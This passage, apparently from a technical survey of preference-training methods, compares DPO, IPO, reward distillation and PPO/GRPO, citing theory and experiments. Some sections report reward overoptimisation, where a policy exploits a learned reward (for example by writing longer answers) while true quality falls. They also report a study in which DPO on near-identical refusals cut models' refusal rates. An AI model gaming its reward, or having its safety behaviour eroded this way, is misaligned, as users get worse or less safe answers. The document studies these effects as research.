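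$$\left(\ell_w-\ell_l-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

Here $\ell_w$ and $\ell_l$ are the log-ratios, $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, of the chosen and rejected answers. The target of $\frac{1}{2\beta}$ comes from counting each pair in both orders. The difference between the log-ratios should be $1/\beta$ when the chosen answer comes first (label 1) and 0 when the rejected answer comes first (label 0), so the best compromise is halfway between the two.

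If two answers, A and B, are equally likely under the reference policy and everyone prefers A, IPO gives A a probability of 0.51 when $\beta=10$, 0.62 when $\beta=1$ and 0.993 when $\beta=0.1$. DPO's optimum gives A a probability of 1 for all three values of $\beta$.

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that IPO's fixed target can be too small to reverse a wrong ranking in the reference policy. With $\beta=0.1$ the target is 5. If the reference policy makes the rejected answer $e^6\approx403$ times as likely as the chosen one, a policy with zero IPO loss still makes the rejected answer 2.7 times as likely. This problem is hard to avoid in any method where $\beta$ effectively limits how far the policy moves from the reference.

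*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) describes how an extra label favouring one response over another can shrink the gap between them under IPO. Suppose the labels put A above B and B above C. IPO sets each of those gaps to the same target margin, so A ends up two margins above C. Adding a label that puts A above C shrinks the gap between them to 4/3 of a margin, because the loss pulls every labelled pair towards the same gap.

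IPO's optimum also depends on which answers were compared. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) derives the optimum as an explicit function of the preferences, the reference policy and how the answers were sampled. If A beats B 90% of the time and C 60% of the time, A's reward is 0.87 when nine in ten of its comparisons are with B, and 0.63 when nine in ten are with C. DPO avoids this dependence if the Bradley–Terry model is correct and the data are plentiful, since the reward gaps are then the same however often each pair is compared.

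### Why a reward model helps with the same labels

An explicit reward model learns from the same labels with the same loss, so when every label for a pair favors the same response, an infinite gap between the two rewards also minimizes its loss. But two-stage RLHF is often less prone to this problem in practice.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' explanation is that reward models underfit. Because developers regularise them, the learned reward gap between A and B is finite, say 3. The KL penalty can then restrain the policy, and with $\beta=1$ the optimal policy multiplies the odds of A over B by about 20. DPO has no separate reward model to underfit. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) likewise describes removing the learned reward as removing a source of regularisation.

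A developer can also stop DPO early. But Fisch and colleagues point out that, for these pairs, $\beta$ affects only how fast the policy approaches the degenerate solution. In two-stage RLHF, a developer can decide separately how closely to fit the labels and how far to move the policy.

The protection is weak when $\beta$ is as small as InstructGPT's 0.02, because even a finite reward gap then makes the policy almost certain to produce A. The restraint on the policy then comes mostly from the length of the reinforcement learning run, which is again a form of early stopping.

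### Answers that the data do not cover

In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) ask how much of the space of answers the data must cover for each method to have a guarantee. They measure coverage by how much more likely a policy is to produce an answer than the reference policy, which they assume generated the answers in the dataset.

*Global coverage* means that some constant $C$ satisfies

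$$\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\le C$$

for every policy, prompt and answer. A policy could put all its probability on any one answer, so the reference policy must give every answer a probability of at least $1/C$. That is an enormous demand. For the short GPT-2 continuations of Ziegler and colleagues, $C$ would have to be at least $10^{113}$. *Local coverage* asks for the same kind of limit only for policies within some fixed KL divergence of the reference.

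Song and colleagues prove that DPO and IPO need global coverage, using an example with three answers. Here is a version with $\beta=1$:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Optimal policy | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Another policy with the same DPO loss | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.10 |

The last policy's implicit rewards for A and B are each 0.1 too low, but the gap between them is exactly right, and the DPO loss depends only on that gap. The probability missing from A and B has gone to C, which the reference policy never produces, so the KL divergence is infinite and the penalised objective is minus infinity. With a real language model both are finite, but if the reference probability of C were $10^{-20}$, C would still add about 4.4 to the divergence.

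Reinforcement learning is safer here because it measures the divergence on the policy's own answers, so it penalises a policy that often answers C. Suppose the learned reward always lies between $-R$ and $R$. The best policy scores at least as well on the penalised objective as the reference policy, and its reward can be at most $2R$ higher, so its divergence is at most $2R/\beta$. Local coverage within that distance is then enough. Song and colleagues show that the policy falls short of the optimum by at most an amount proportional to $C_{\text{local}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the mean squared error of the learned reward on the reference policy's answers. The corresponding bound for DPO uses the global constant instead of the local one.

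The argument depends on the limit $R$. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model that gave C an unlimited reward would make reinforcement learning fail in the same way, but developers routinely clip or normalise rewards. DPO's implicit reward has no built-in limit.

The guarantee can also be weak. With $R=1$ and $\beta=0.02$, it allows a divergence of 100, and a policy within that limit can still make some answers enormously more likely than the reference does. The counterexample shows that some policies with the lowest DPO loss are bad, but not that training produces them.

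Hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO) is a repair to DPO that adds a real KL penalty. At each step the policy generates new answers to the training prompts, and the algorithm estimates the penalty by comparing their log-probabilities under the policy and the reference model. Nobody labels these answers and no reward model scores them. HyPO therefore restores the fresh samples that DPO removed, but not the reward model.

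On the Reddit summaries, a 2.8-billion-parameter model had a win rate, as judged by GPT-4, of 44% with DPO and 50% with HyPO, which also cut the divergence from 69 to 49. For a model half that size, the win rate rose from 42% to 46%. The general chat tests used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with its last four layers fine-tuned. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model, the length-adjusted win rate was 26.0% before training, 28.4% after DPO and 30.7% after HyPO. On MT-Bench, another benchmark, DPO lowered the score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09.

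HyPO still did worse on the summaries than PPO did in published results, so measuring the divergence on fresh answers recovers only part of the advantage of reinforcement learning. Song and colleagues suggest that the rest may come from a reward model that generalises better.

### Chosen answers that become less likely

The coverage example has a close relative that shows up in ordinary training runs. The DPO loss depends on how likely the chosen answer is relative to the rejected one, so it can fall while both become less likely. Suppose both start with a probability of 0.10, and $\beta=1$:

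| | Chosen | Rejected | All other answers | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.693 |
| Chosen answer rises | 0.18 | 0.018 | 0.802 | 0.095 |
| Both answers fall | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.945 | 0.095 |

The last two rows have the same loss. In the last row, training has halved the probability of the answer people liked and moved 0.145 of probability to answers that nobody rated. IPO has the same weakness. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that IPO keeps the ratio between the two answers' probabilities close to its reference value, but not the probabilities themselves.

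A network uses the same weights for every answer, so training it to make the rejected answer less likely can also make a similar chosen answer less likely. Pal and colleagues (2024) attributed this to pairs with a small edit distance, meaning only a few changes turn one answer into the other. They proposed adding a term to the loss to keep the chosen answer likely.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call the effect *likelihood displacement*, and showed that it doesn't need long answers or many examples. They trained three models with DPO on a single prompt, which asked whether the model agreed with a statement, with one-token answers. The table gives the largest fall during training, averaged over ten choices of prompt:

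| Model | Preference | Probability of chosen token | Notable tokens that rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Other spellings of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | "No" with a leading space, but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Other spellings of "no", but also "yes", "Yeah" |

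The first case is harmless, since the meaning survives. In the others, training a model to prefer one answer made its opposite more likely.

This failure comes from how a model scores tokens. The model represents the text so far as a list of numbers, called the *hidden embedding*, and scores each token by taking the inner product of this list with the token's own list. Training on a pair moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the chosen token's list minus the rejected token's list. When the two tokens are similar, their lists mostly cancel, and the remaining direction may have little to do with the chosen token's meaning.

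An example with one number per token shows this. Let "Yes" be 1, "No" be −1 and "Never" be −2. "No" minus "Never" is 1, so training moves the hidden embedding in the positive direction, away from both negative answers. If it moves by 2, the scores of the three tokens change by 2, −2 and −4. Starting from probabilities of 0.05, 0.85 and 0.10, "Yes" rises to 0.76, "No" falls to 0.24 and "Never" falls to 0.004. With $\beta=1$, the loss drops as intended, from 0.693 to 0.127.

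For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of similarity that they call the CHES score. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the model's hidden embeddings over the tokens of the chosen answer, and $H_l$ the same for the rejected one:

$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

They sorted a public preference dataset by this score and trained models on groups of 512 pairs. The chosen answers' log-probabilities fell more in groups with higher scores and rose in the groups with the lowest scores. Edit distance, the measure Pal and colleagues suggested, did not predict the falls.

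The effect can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues took two models that already refused most unsafe requests and tried to make them refuse more often. For each request, they sampled two answers from the model being trained and marked refusals as preferred. Both answers were refusals for over 70% of the requests, so DPO was training the model to prefer one refusal to another. The refusal rate fell from 74% to 33% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 81% to 55% for Gemma-2B-IT. Because each model was trained on its own answers, the failure was not due to data from another model.

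Adding an imitation loss on the chosen answers prevented the drop. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusal rates further. Razin and colleagues got similar results when they kept up to 15% of the pairs, but refusal rates fell again when they kept more. Filtering works but discards most of the labels, at least when the pairs consist of a model's own near-identical refusals.

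Developers should sometimes want the probabilities of chosen answers to fall, because if the best answer isn't in the dataset, a good policy has to take probability from the answers that are. Song and colleagues simulated this with 100 answers described by 16 features, and preferences among only 50 of them. Both DPO and reinforcement learning made the chosen answers less likely and the best answer, which was outside the data, more likely. When the researchers removed the shared features, so that learning about one answer revealed nothing about another, DPO still moved probability to unseen answers but didn't favor good ones.

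Another argument is that some decline in the probability of chosen answers is unavoidable. Developers often begin by fine-tuning the reference policy on the chosen answers. If the reference policy's answers then have the same distribution as the chosen ones, the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over chosen answers is $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, which is zero at the start of training and negative once the two policies differ. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that as this average fell on held-out data, win rates first improved and then got worse. Song and colleagues object to the premise because they find it more natural to assume that the reference policy resembles the source of both answers in a pair, not just the chosen ones.

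So a falling probability is a poor warning sign by itself. It matters which answers gain probability, and the DPO loss contains no information about that. In an extreme case, where no answer appears in more than one pair and the policy can set each answer's probability freely, Fisch and colleagues prove that any policy reaches the lowest possible loss if it gives rejected answers zero probability and chosen answers any probability above zero. In a simplified model that ignores word order, they also show that the probability goes to texts that repeat whichever word most distinguishes the chosen answer from the rejected one.

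### Overoptimisation without a reward model

When reinforcement learning optimizes a policy too far against a learned reward, the reward keeps rising while true quality falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. To avoid the expense of collecting many human labels, they used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human labelers. They trained a second "proxy" reward model on comparisons labelled by the gold model, then trained the policy against the proxy. This let them check the policy's gold score at any point in training.

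For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed a simple curve. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, then

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ change smoothly with the size of the reward model. The curve rises, peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$ and then declines. With $a=1$ and $b=0.5$, for example, the best policy has a divergence of about 7.4, and the gain falls to zero at about 55. Best-of-N sampling follows a different curve.

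The usual explanation is that the policy produces answers unlike any the reward model was trained on, and the reward model overrates some of them. DPO has no explicit reward model to exploit, so one might expect it to avoid the problem. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) tested this on the Reddit summaries with DPO, IPO and the SLiC loss. They used models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and seven values of $\beta$, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

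With all three methods, win rates rose as the policy moved away from the reference, then fell. With small values of $\beta$, which let the policy move far, most runs of the largest model did best after a quarter of a single pass through the data, then declined. The 1-billion-parameter model moved furthest and got worse soonest. IPO declined less than DPO and SLiC, as its designers had predicted, and at the largest size it showed little or no decline.

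The curve from Gao and colleagues fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the divergence. But a quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well, so the data support a rise and then a fall in win rate more than they support the particular formula. The two studies also can't show which route overoptimises more at a given divergence, because one measured a gold model's score and the other measured win rates judged by GPT-4.

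Among models of the same size, the win rate had no clear relation to the DPO loss or to how often the implicit reward ranked pairs correctly. A developer who picks the checkpoint with the lowest loss may therefore pick one well past the peak win rate. Correcting for length, a feature that DPO is known to exploit, didn't remove the rise and fall in win rate.

Rafailov and colleagues (2024) attribute the decline to a shortage of constraints. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, and the data contain one label preferring A to B and one preferring B to A. If the reference probabilities are equal, every policy that makes A and B equally likely minimizes the DPO loss. These policies include one that gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each and, in the limit, one that always answers C. In a small simulation with a single preference between two sequences, DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved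 substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

This is the same coverage problem, arising over the course of training. In two-stage RLHF, a reward model's mistake about C does harm only once the policy samples C, and the developer can clip the reward or collect labels on C before training further. In direct training, a mistake about C is itself a change in how often the model generates C.

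### Putting the reward model back

Fisch and colleagues propose a compromise that restores the reward model and leaves out reinforcement learning. They first fit an explicit reward model $r$ to the comparisons. Then they train the policy so that the gaps in its implicit reward $\hat r_\theta$ match the model's, by minimising

$$\Big(\big[r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big]-\big[\hat r_\theta(x,y_1)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_2)\big]\Big)^2$$

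This *reward distillation* addresses the problem of unanimous labels by training toward the finite gap between the reward model's scores. It takes little more compute than DPO, since the reward model can score the whole dataset once in advance. The pairs need no human labels, so a developer can add as many as the budget allows. Fisch and colleagues prove that the best policy is the same as in two-stage RLHF if the pairs include every possible answer. That condition is a form of global coverage, so distillation on the original pairs does little to solve the problem of unseen answers.

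One version of distillation is meant to guard against a bad reward model. It uses several reward models and trains the policy to match whichever is closest to it on each batch. It also adds a penalty on $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, which discourages the policy from abandoning answers that the reference model gives. In theory, this amounts to choosing the policy with the best worst case over a set of plausible rewards.

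To test robustness, they relabelled the Reddit summaries with an "oracle" reward model and picked training sets of 30,000 pairs, varying the share in which the longer summary won from 20% to 80%. When longer summaries won half the time or less, every version with distillation beat DPO and IPO, and the version with several reward models was generally best. When longer summaries won more than 60% of the time, plain distillation did best. DPO with only the extra penalty added did not beat the distilled versions, which suggests that most of the benefit came from the reward model.

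The gains depended on the bias. On Anthropic's helpfulness data with no bias added, the ensemble version beat the starting policy 65.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% for DPO. Fisch and colleagues had also built the ensemble from reward models with different preferences about length, which was the bias they were testing, and a developer who doesn't know what is wrong with the labels can't choose an ensemble so well.

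### Changing the penalty

Another repair keeps DPO's single stage but replaces the KL divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Logarithms grow slowly, so the divergence can stay small even when the ratio is huge. Suppose a policy moves 1% of its probability to an answer that the reference gives with probability $2\times10^{-24}$. The ratio for that answer is about $5\times10^{21}$, yet the KL divergence is only about 0.5. Song and colleagues therefore warn that a small KL divergence can coexist with enormous errors. They conjecture that a KL penalty is too weak for a guarantee that requires the data to cover only the optimal policy. Earlier work had reached such a guarantee, but its algorithm required too much computation for language models.

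Huang and colleagues (2024) answered with the chi-squared divergence, which averages the ratio itself. In the example that average is about $5\times10^{19}$, so no sensible policy would make the move. They penalise both divergences together, which changes DPO's implicit reward from $\beta\log\rho$ to

$$\beta\,(\rho+\log\rho),\qquad \rho=\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

The rest of the DPO loss can stay the same. With $\beta=1$, an implicit reward of 10 corresponds to making an answer 22,000 times more likely under DPO, but only 7.9 times more likely under the new formula. Huang and colleagues prove that, with the new formula, the data need to cover only the policy a developer hopes to match, not every policy the method could produce.

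The new term restrains answers that become much more likely, but it has almost no effect on answers that become less likely, because the logarithm still goes to minus infinity as $\rho$ approaches zero. A unanimous label can therefore still drive the rejected answer's probability to zero unless the developer also caps the reward gap.

*Explicit Preference Optimization*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025, attributes the fault to DPO's defining step, which is to write the reward in terms of the policy. The paper proves that losses built this way regularise the policy poorly and behave oddly as $\beta$ moves the solution between the reference policy and what people prefer. Its method, EXPO, starts from penalty terms chosen to have the right properties and defines no implicit reward. EXPO matched or beat DPO in the paper's experiments, which is evidence that a direct method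 can work without either an explicit or an implicit reward. However, a better penalty still gives the policy no information about the quality of answers that nobody compared.

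## Experiments comparing direct training with reinforcement learning

Two-stage RLHF with PPO differs from DPO on a fixed dataset in three ways. It uses a reward model, trains on fresh samples and has a different optimiser. The first large comparisons, in spring 2024, mostly changed all three at once. Experiments that changed only one suggest that fresh samples account for most of the difference in performance.

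### PPO against DPO on a fixed dataset

In early 2024, DPO led many academic benchmarks, although the best-known chatbots were trained with PPO. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, suspected that academic versions of PPO were badly tuned. They modified a standard implementation by rescaling the advantages within each batch, using much larger batches, and letting the reference policy slowly follow the policy being trained.

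On code, the changes determined whether PPO improved on supervised fine-tuning or made the model worse. The team trained a 34-billion-parameter version of Code Llama on APPS, a set of programming problems, and rewarded programs that passed the test cases. With five attempts per problem, the model solved 38.6% of the introductory problems after supervised fine-tuning alone. Basic PPO lowered this to 18.0%. Adding the three changes one after another raised it to 38.1%, 42.3% and 44.4%.

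Tuning PPO made little difference for chat. Xu and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on Anthropic's dialogue data and scored its answers with a reward model not used in training. DPO averaged 0.611, basic PPO 0.706 and tuned PPO 0.718. Human raters preferred tuned PPO's answers 45% of the time and DPO's 29% of the time, and called the rest ties. With GPT-4 as the judge, PPO beat DPO by 42 to 30 on 100 prompts, a margin that could easily be due to chance.

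DPO did worst on code. On CodeContests, a harder set of problems, each model wrote 1,000 programs per problem and submitted ten. The fine-tuned model solved 15.2% of the problems, and PPO raised this to 22.4%. A model trained with DPO on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset solved none and often wrote meaningless code. Test cases replaced the reward model here, so a bad reward model can't explain the difference.

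The tuning was unequal, however. For DPO, the team searched over batch sizes and tried a few values of $\beta$, but reported only one learning rate. PPO also had the advantage of a moving reference policy over DPO with a fixed one, although this added only about 2 points on the introductory problems.

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, tuned the two methods more evenly. In pilot runs, they tried three values of $\beta$ and three learning rates for DPO, and four weights on the KL penalty and several batch sizes for PPO. They then used each method to train Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model, on five preference datasets. They trained PPO's reward model on the same pairs as DPO and ran PPO on the same prompts.

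PPO outperformed DPO on all five datasets, but only by an average of 0.7 points over 11 benchmarks. It scored 2.9 points higher than DPO in coding and 1.3 higher in reasoning, but 2.5 lower in truthfulness. PPO models wrote out their working on maths problems far more often, which may explain some of their advantage in reasoning. PPO's average lead of 2.3 points in safety came almost entirely from one dataset of public chatbot conversations, on which it scored 79.4 and DPO scored 67.3. On each of the other four datasets, the two methods' safety scores were within a point of each other.

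The choice of data mattered much more than the choice between DPO and PPO. Across 14 datasets, DPO's average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. On the best dataset, PPO scored 62.2 with a 13-billion-parameter reward model and 62.8 with a 70-billion-parameter one. The larger reward model was clearly better at ranking answers. Using it to choose the best of 16 answers improved on the starting model by 10.3 points, compared with 5.8 for the smaller one. Little of that improvement carried over to the trained policy, except on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, where accuracy rose from 53% to 58%.

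PPO can use unlabelled prompts, which helped with maths. When Ivison and colleagues used GSM8K's training questions as prompts, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model, accuracy on the test questions rose from 46% to 62%. Mixing extra maths and coding prompts into the general set didn't raise the overall average.

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) found a larger gap on GSM8K, but with much smaller models. At 1.5 billion parameters, an online reinforcement learning method solved 58.0% of the problems, supervised fine-tuning 54.4% and ordinary DPO 49.8%. At 0.5 billion parameters, reinforcement learning did slightly worse than the best offline methods and used 46 times as much compute. According to the paper, reinforcement learning worked better at the larger size because only the larger model found enough correct solutions to learn from its own attempts. The study also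 tested 20 DPO variants with different losses, using five random seeds each. Only one differed significantly from the original, and it was worse, so the loss is unlikely to be what limits DPO's performance.

### DPO with new answers

The DPO loss can use pairs from any source, including the policy being trained. Training is *on-policy* if the current policy generates the answers, and *online* if a labeller judges new answers during training. The two usually occur together. In each round of *iterative DPO*, the policy answers a batch of prompts, a labeller compares the answers, and DPO trains the policy on all the pairs. The updated policy then starts the next round.

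*Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested online AI feedback, in which a language model labels the policy's new answers at every training step. The policy's behaviour took about 2,000 training steps, or about 256,000 samples, to change visibly. People can't label that many answers while a training run waits, so online DPO in practice needs an automatic labeller.

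That labeller is often an explicit reward model, as in all the earlier online methods that Guo and colleagues list, including iterative DPO. Other methods use a prompted language model, as in *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), which compares ways of choosing new pairs to train on. Liu and colleagues' survey also describes a "self-rewarding" model that grades its own answers on a five-point scale. All these methods drop the reinforcement learning algorithm but still need something to judge the answers.

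Guo and colleagues trained the smallest version of Google's PaLM 2 with online and offline DPO. On Reddit summaries, human raters preferred online DPO 64% of the time and offline DPO 8%. The figures were 59% and 20% for helpfulness, and 60% and 4% for harmlessness. Training online improved IPO and SLiC just as much. Offline DPO's win rate against the starting model also fell sharply after about 3,500 steps, while online DPO's kept rising.

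These comparisons changed the labels as well as the answers, because offline DPO learned from human choices and online DPO from those of the largest PaLM 2. Guo and colleagues repeated the summarisation test with smaller labellers, using another model, Gemini Pro, as the judge:

| Labeller for online DPO | Win rate against offline DPO |
|---|---|
| Extra small, the same size as the policy | 36% |
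| Small | 47% |
| Large | 82% |

New answers judged by a weak labeller worked less well than old answers labelled by humans. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* attributes nearly all the gains from training on AI feedback to the common practice of using a stronger model to judge answers than to write the examples for supervised fine-tuning.

Xu and colleagues also tried iterative DPO, using a learned reward model to label answers. In a dialogue test, this raised DPO's score from 0.611 to 0.678, nearly two-thirds of the way to PPO's 0.718. On another dataset, where labellers had judged safety and helpfulness separately, DPO gave safe answers 72% of the time, and two rounds of iterative DPO raised this to 99.7%, level with PPO. But after four rounds, iterative DPO still scored 3.0 points lower on helpfulness than a publicly released model, while PPO from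 the same starting point scored 4.5 points higher than that model.

Part of DPO's trouble with safety came from its training pairs. When the team removed pairs in which both answers were safe or both were unsafe, ordinary DPO reached 95.8% safe answers without any new samples. It became less helpful, because it could no longer learn from pairs of safe answers which one was more useful.

### When new answers help

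A reward model trained on the same comparisons as DPO adds no new information about what people want when it labels new answers, so it isn't obvious that those answers should help. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, tested when they help by keeping the algorithm and reward model the same and varying how old the samples were. They used 64 samples for each PPO gradient step, but drew between 64 and 256 samples before sampling again from the updated policy.

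In one artificial task, shorter answers earned more reward, so the reference policy rarely gave the best answers. Training on fresher samples produced shorter answers in fewer steps. In a second task, answers of average length, about 200 tokens, earned the most reward, and the age of the samples made almost no difference. Fresh samples helped most when the team kept the reward for short answers but shortened 95% of the answers used to train the reward model, so that those answers no longer resembled the reference policy's.

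Ordinary preference training is probably closer to the first task. Labellers tend to favour answers longer than a model's typical ones, so the best-rated answers are often ones that the reference policy seldom produces. Tajwar and colleagues checked this on general instructions, using a 1.4-billion-parameter model and a reward model in place of human labellers. They used two simpler algorithms instead of PPO, and fresher samples again led to higher reward.

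Samples can be used more than once. In the task with short answers, PPO did about as well with eight gradient steps on the same samples as with one. PPO's clipping probably helps. A method that imitated the best samples improved with two steps per sample but got worse with many more.

The new answers might help only because they are better written or more varied than those in a fixed dataset. Researchers at Google DeepMind tested such explanations in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) and found that neither the coverage nor the quality of the offline data could explain the gap by itself. According to Ivison and colleagues, these experiments used the IPO loss with both static and updated data, so PPO didn't cause the gap.

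The DeepMind study also found that offline training made policies better at telling which of two answers people prefer, but worse at writing good answers. Online training had the opposite effect. This fits the earlier finding that DPO's loss poorly predicts its win rate, since the loss measures only how well the policy distinguishes the preferred answer in each pair.

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) attributes the advantage to changes in the data during training. Suppose C is the best answer to a prompt, but the reference policy gives it only 1% of the time. Of 1,000 pairs sampled from the reference policy, about 20 compare C with another answer. If training on them raises C's probability to 20%, about 320 of the next 1,000 pairs, sampled from the updated policy, will compare C with another answer. Each round makes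 the next one more informative, even without a special exploration method.

They prove that online DPO's error shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds if each batch is large enough. Under the same assumptions, a method limited to the starting policy's answers needs, in the worst case, a hundred times as many comparisons to reduce its error to a tenth. The proof covers policies for which each answer's log-probability relative to the reference is a weighted sum of fixed features, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt.

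The condition on batch size matters because if C had a probability of one in a million, a batch of 1,000 pairs would almost certainly miss it. Online DPO would then have no more to learn from than PPO. The proof also assumes that the labels follow people's true preferences, but an automatic labeller makes mistakes, and sampling more often doesn't correct them.

Kim and colleagues also design a way of choosing pairs, partly in advance, that is guaranteed to get close to the optimal policy in only two rounds of sampling. On this account, the benefit comes from informative comparisons, and sampling from the current policy is a simple way to get them. This doesn't directly contradict the DeepMind result, which concerned the coverage of offline data rather than how coverage improves as the policy changes.

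### Changing only the optimiser

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, most cleanly separated the effect of sampling from that of the optimiser. They compared DPO with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which is derived from PPO but has no value function. GRPO samples several answers to each prompt and calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the average reward from that answer's reward. If three of eight answers to a maths problem are correct, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.375. Each correct answer has an advantage of 0.625, and each wrong one has −0.375.

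Online DPO instead formed pairs from the same kind of samples. For maths, it paired a random correct answer with a random wrong one. For general requests, it paired the highest-reward answer with the lowest-reward one. Neither method learned anything from a maths problem if the model got every attempt right or every attempt wrong.

The team started every run from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 Instruct. An automatic checker graded the maths answers, and an existing reward model scored answers to real users' requests. Offline DPO used these judges too, but on answers that the starting model had written before training. Between the extremes was *semi-online* DPO, which updated the model that writes the answers only every few steps. The table gives accuracy on MATH500, a set of maths problems, and scores on two chat benchmarks that use GPT-4 models as judges:

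| Training | MATH500 | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, updated every 10 steps | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Moving from offline to online DPO, which changes only the sampling, added 5 points on MATH500, 12 on Arena-Hard and 30 on AlpacaEval. Replacing online DPO with GRPO, which changes only the optimiser, lowered the MATH500 score by 0.6 points, less than the standard error of either score. GRPO was 8 points worse on AlpacaEval and 4 points better on Arena-Hard. Sampling therefore had a larger and more consistent effect than the optimiser.

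Updating the answer-writing model every 100 steps gave 58.9% on MATH500, as good as updating it every step. Less frequent updates make training easier to organise, because many machines can write answers in parallel while the policy trains. With the team's settings for general requests, however, training was unstable when the model was updated only every 100 steps.

Lanchantin and colleagues found that DPO runs sometimes diverged suddenly, and that this happened less often when they raised a stabilising constant in Adam, the algorithm that updates the weights. For GRPO, sampling more than eight answers per prompt didn't help, and correcting for length made training less stable. On maths, both DPO and GRPO made the model's choice of next token much less varied. Training on a combination of the two losses made no substantial difference.

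The AlpacaEval scores probably overstate how much people would benefit from online training. The reward model gave higher scores to long answers, and answers grew longer during online training. The team chose checkpoints by a score corrected for length, and AlpacaEval also corrects for length, but both benchmarks rely on a language model to judge answers. All the results also come from a single starting model.

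The main comparisons differ in what they changed:

| Comparison | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DPO to PPO, 13-billion-parameter model (Ivison and colleagues) | Reward model, sampling, optimiser | Average score 0.7 points higher |
| DPO to PPO, dialogue (Xu and colleagues) | Reward model, sampling, optimiser | 0.611 to 0.718 |
| Offline to online DPO, summaries (Guo and colleagues) | Labeller, sampling | Raters preferred online DPO, 64% to 8% |
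| Older to fresher samples in PPO (Tajwar and colleagues) | Sampling | Better when the best answers were rare |
| Offline to online DPO, maths (Lanchantin and colleagues) | Sampling | 53.7% to 58.7% |
| Online DPO to GRPO, maths (Lanchantin and colleagues) | Optimiser | 58.7% to 58.1% |
| Iterative DPO to PPO, dialogue (Xu and colleagues) | Optimiser, frequency of sampling | 0.678 to 0.718 |

Two smaller tests also kept the judge and the sampling the same, and both favoured DPO. Guo and colleagues trained a model with online DPO, using the same reward model as their reinforcement learning baseline, and it beat the baseline. Tajwar and colleagues found that when the best answers were rare, on-policy DPO learned faster than PPO and ended with a better policy. Otherwise, the two were about equal. They suggest that directly contrasting a good answer with a bad one gives a stronger, less noisy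 signal, but caution that on-policy DPO won't always do better.

The main evidence that PPO keeps an advantage comes from Xu and colleagues. Their iterative DPO generated new answers far less often than the semi-online runs of Lanchantin and colleagues, with only four rounds in the safety test, so some of the remaining gap may still come from sampling. Xu and colleagues also put more work into tuning PPO than DPO.

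When both methods use fresh samples and the same judge, the remaining gap is small on maths, and neither method consistently leads on chat. The evidence is weaker for hard programming problems, where PPO's lead was largest. On APPS, the pairs for "iterative" DPO came from the starting model, with the dataset's own solution added when none of the model's programs worked. PPO led by 10 points on the introductory problems, but this experiment can't separate the effect of sampling from that of the optimiser.

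## Limited models and limited data: when the two methods give different answers

The proof that DPO and two-stage RLHF reach the same policy assumes unlimited data and networks that can represent any reward or policy. A model class is *realisable* if it contains the right function and *misspecified* if it doesn't. When the reward model or the policy is misspecified, the two methods can produce different policies even with perfect training.

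### The value of each token

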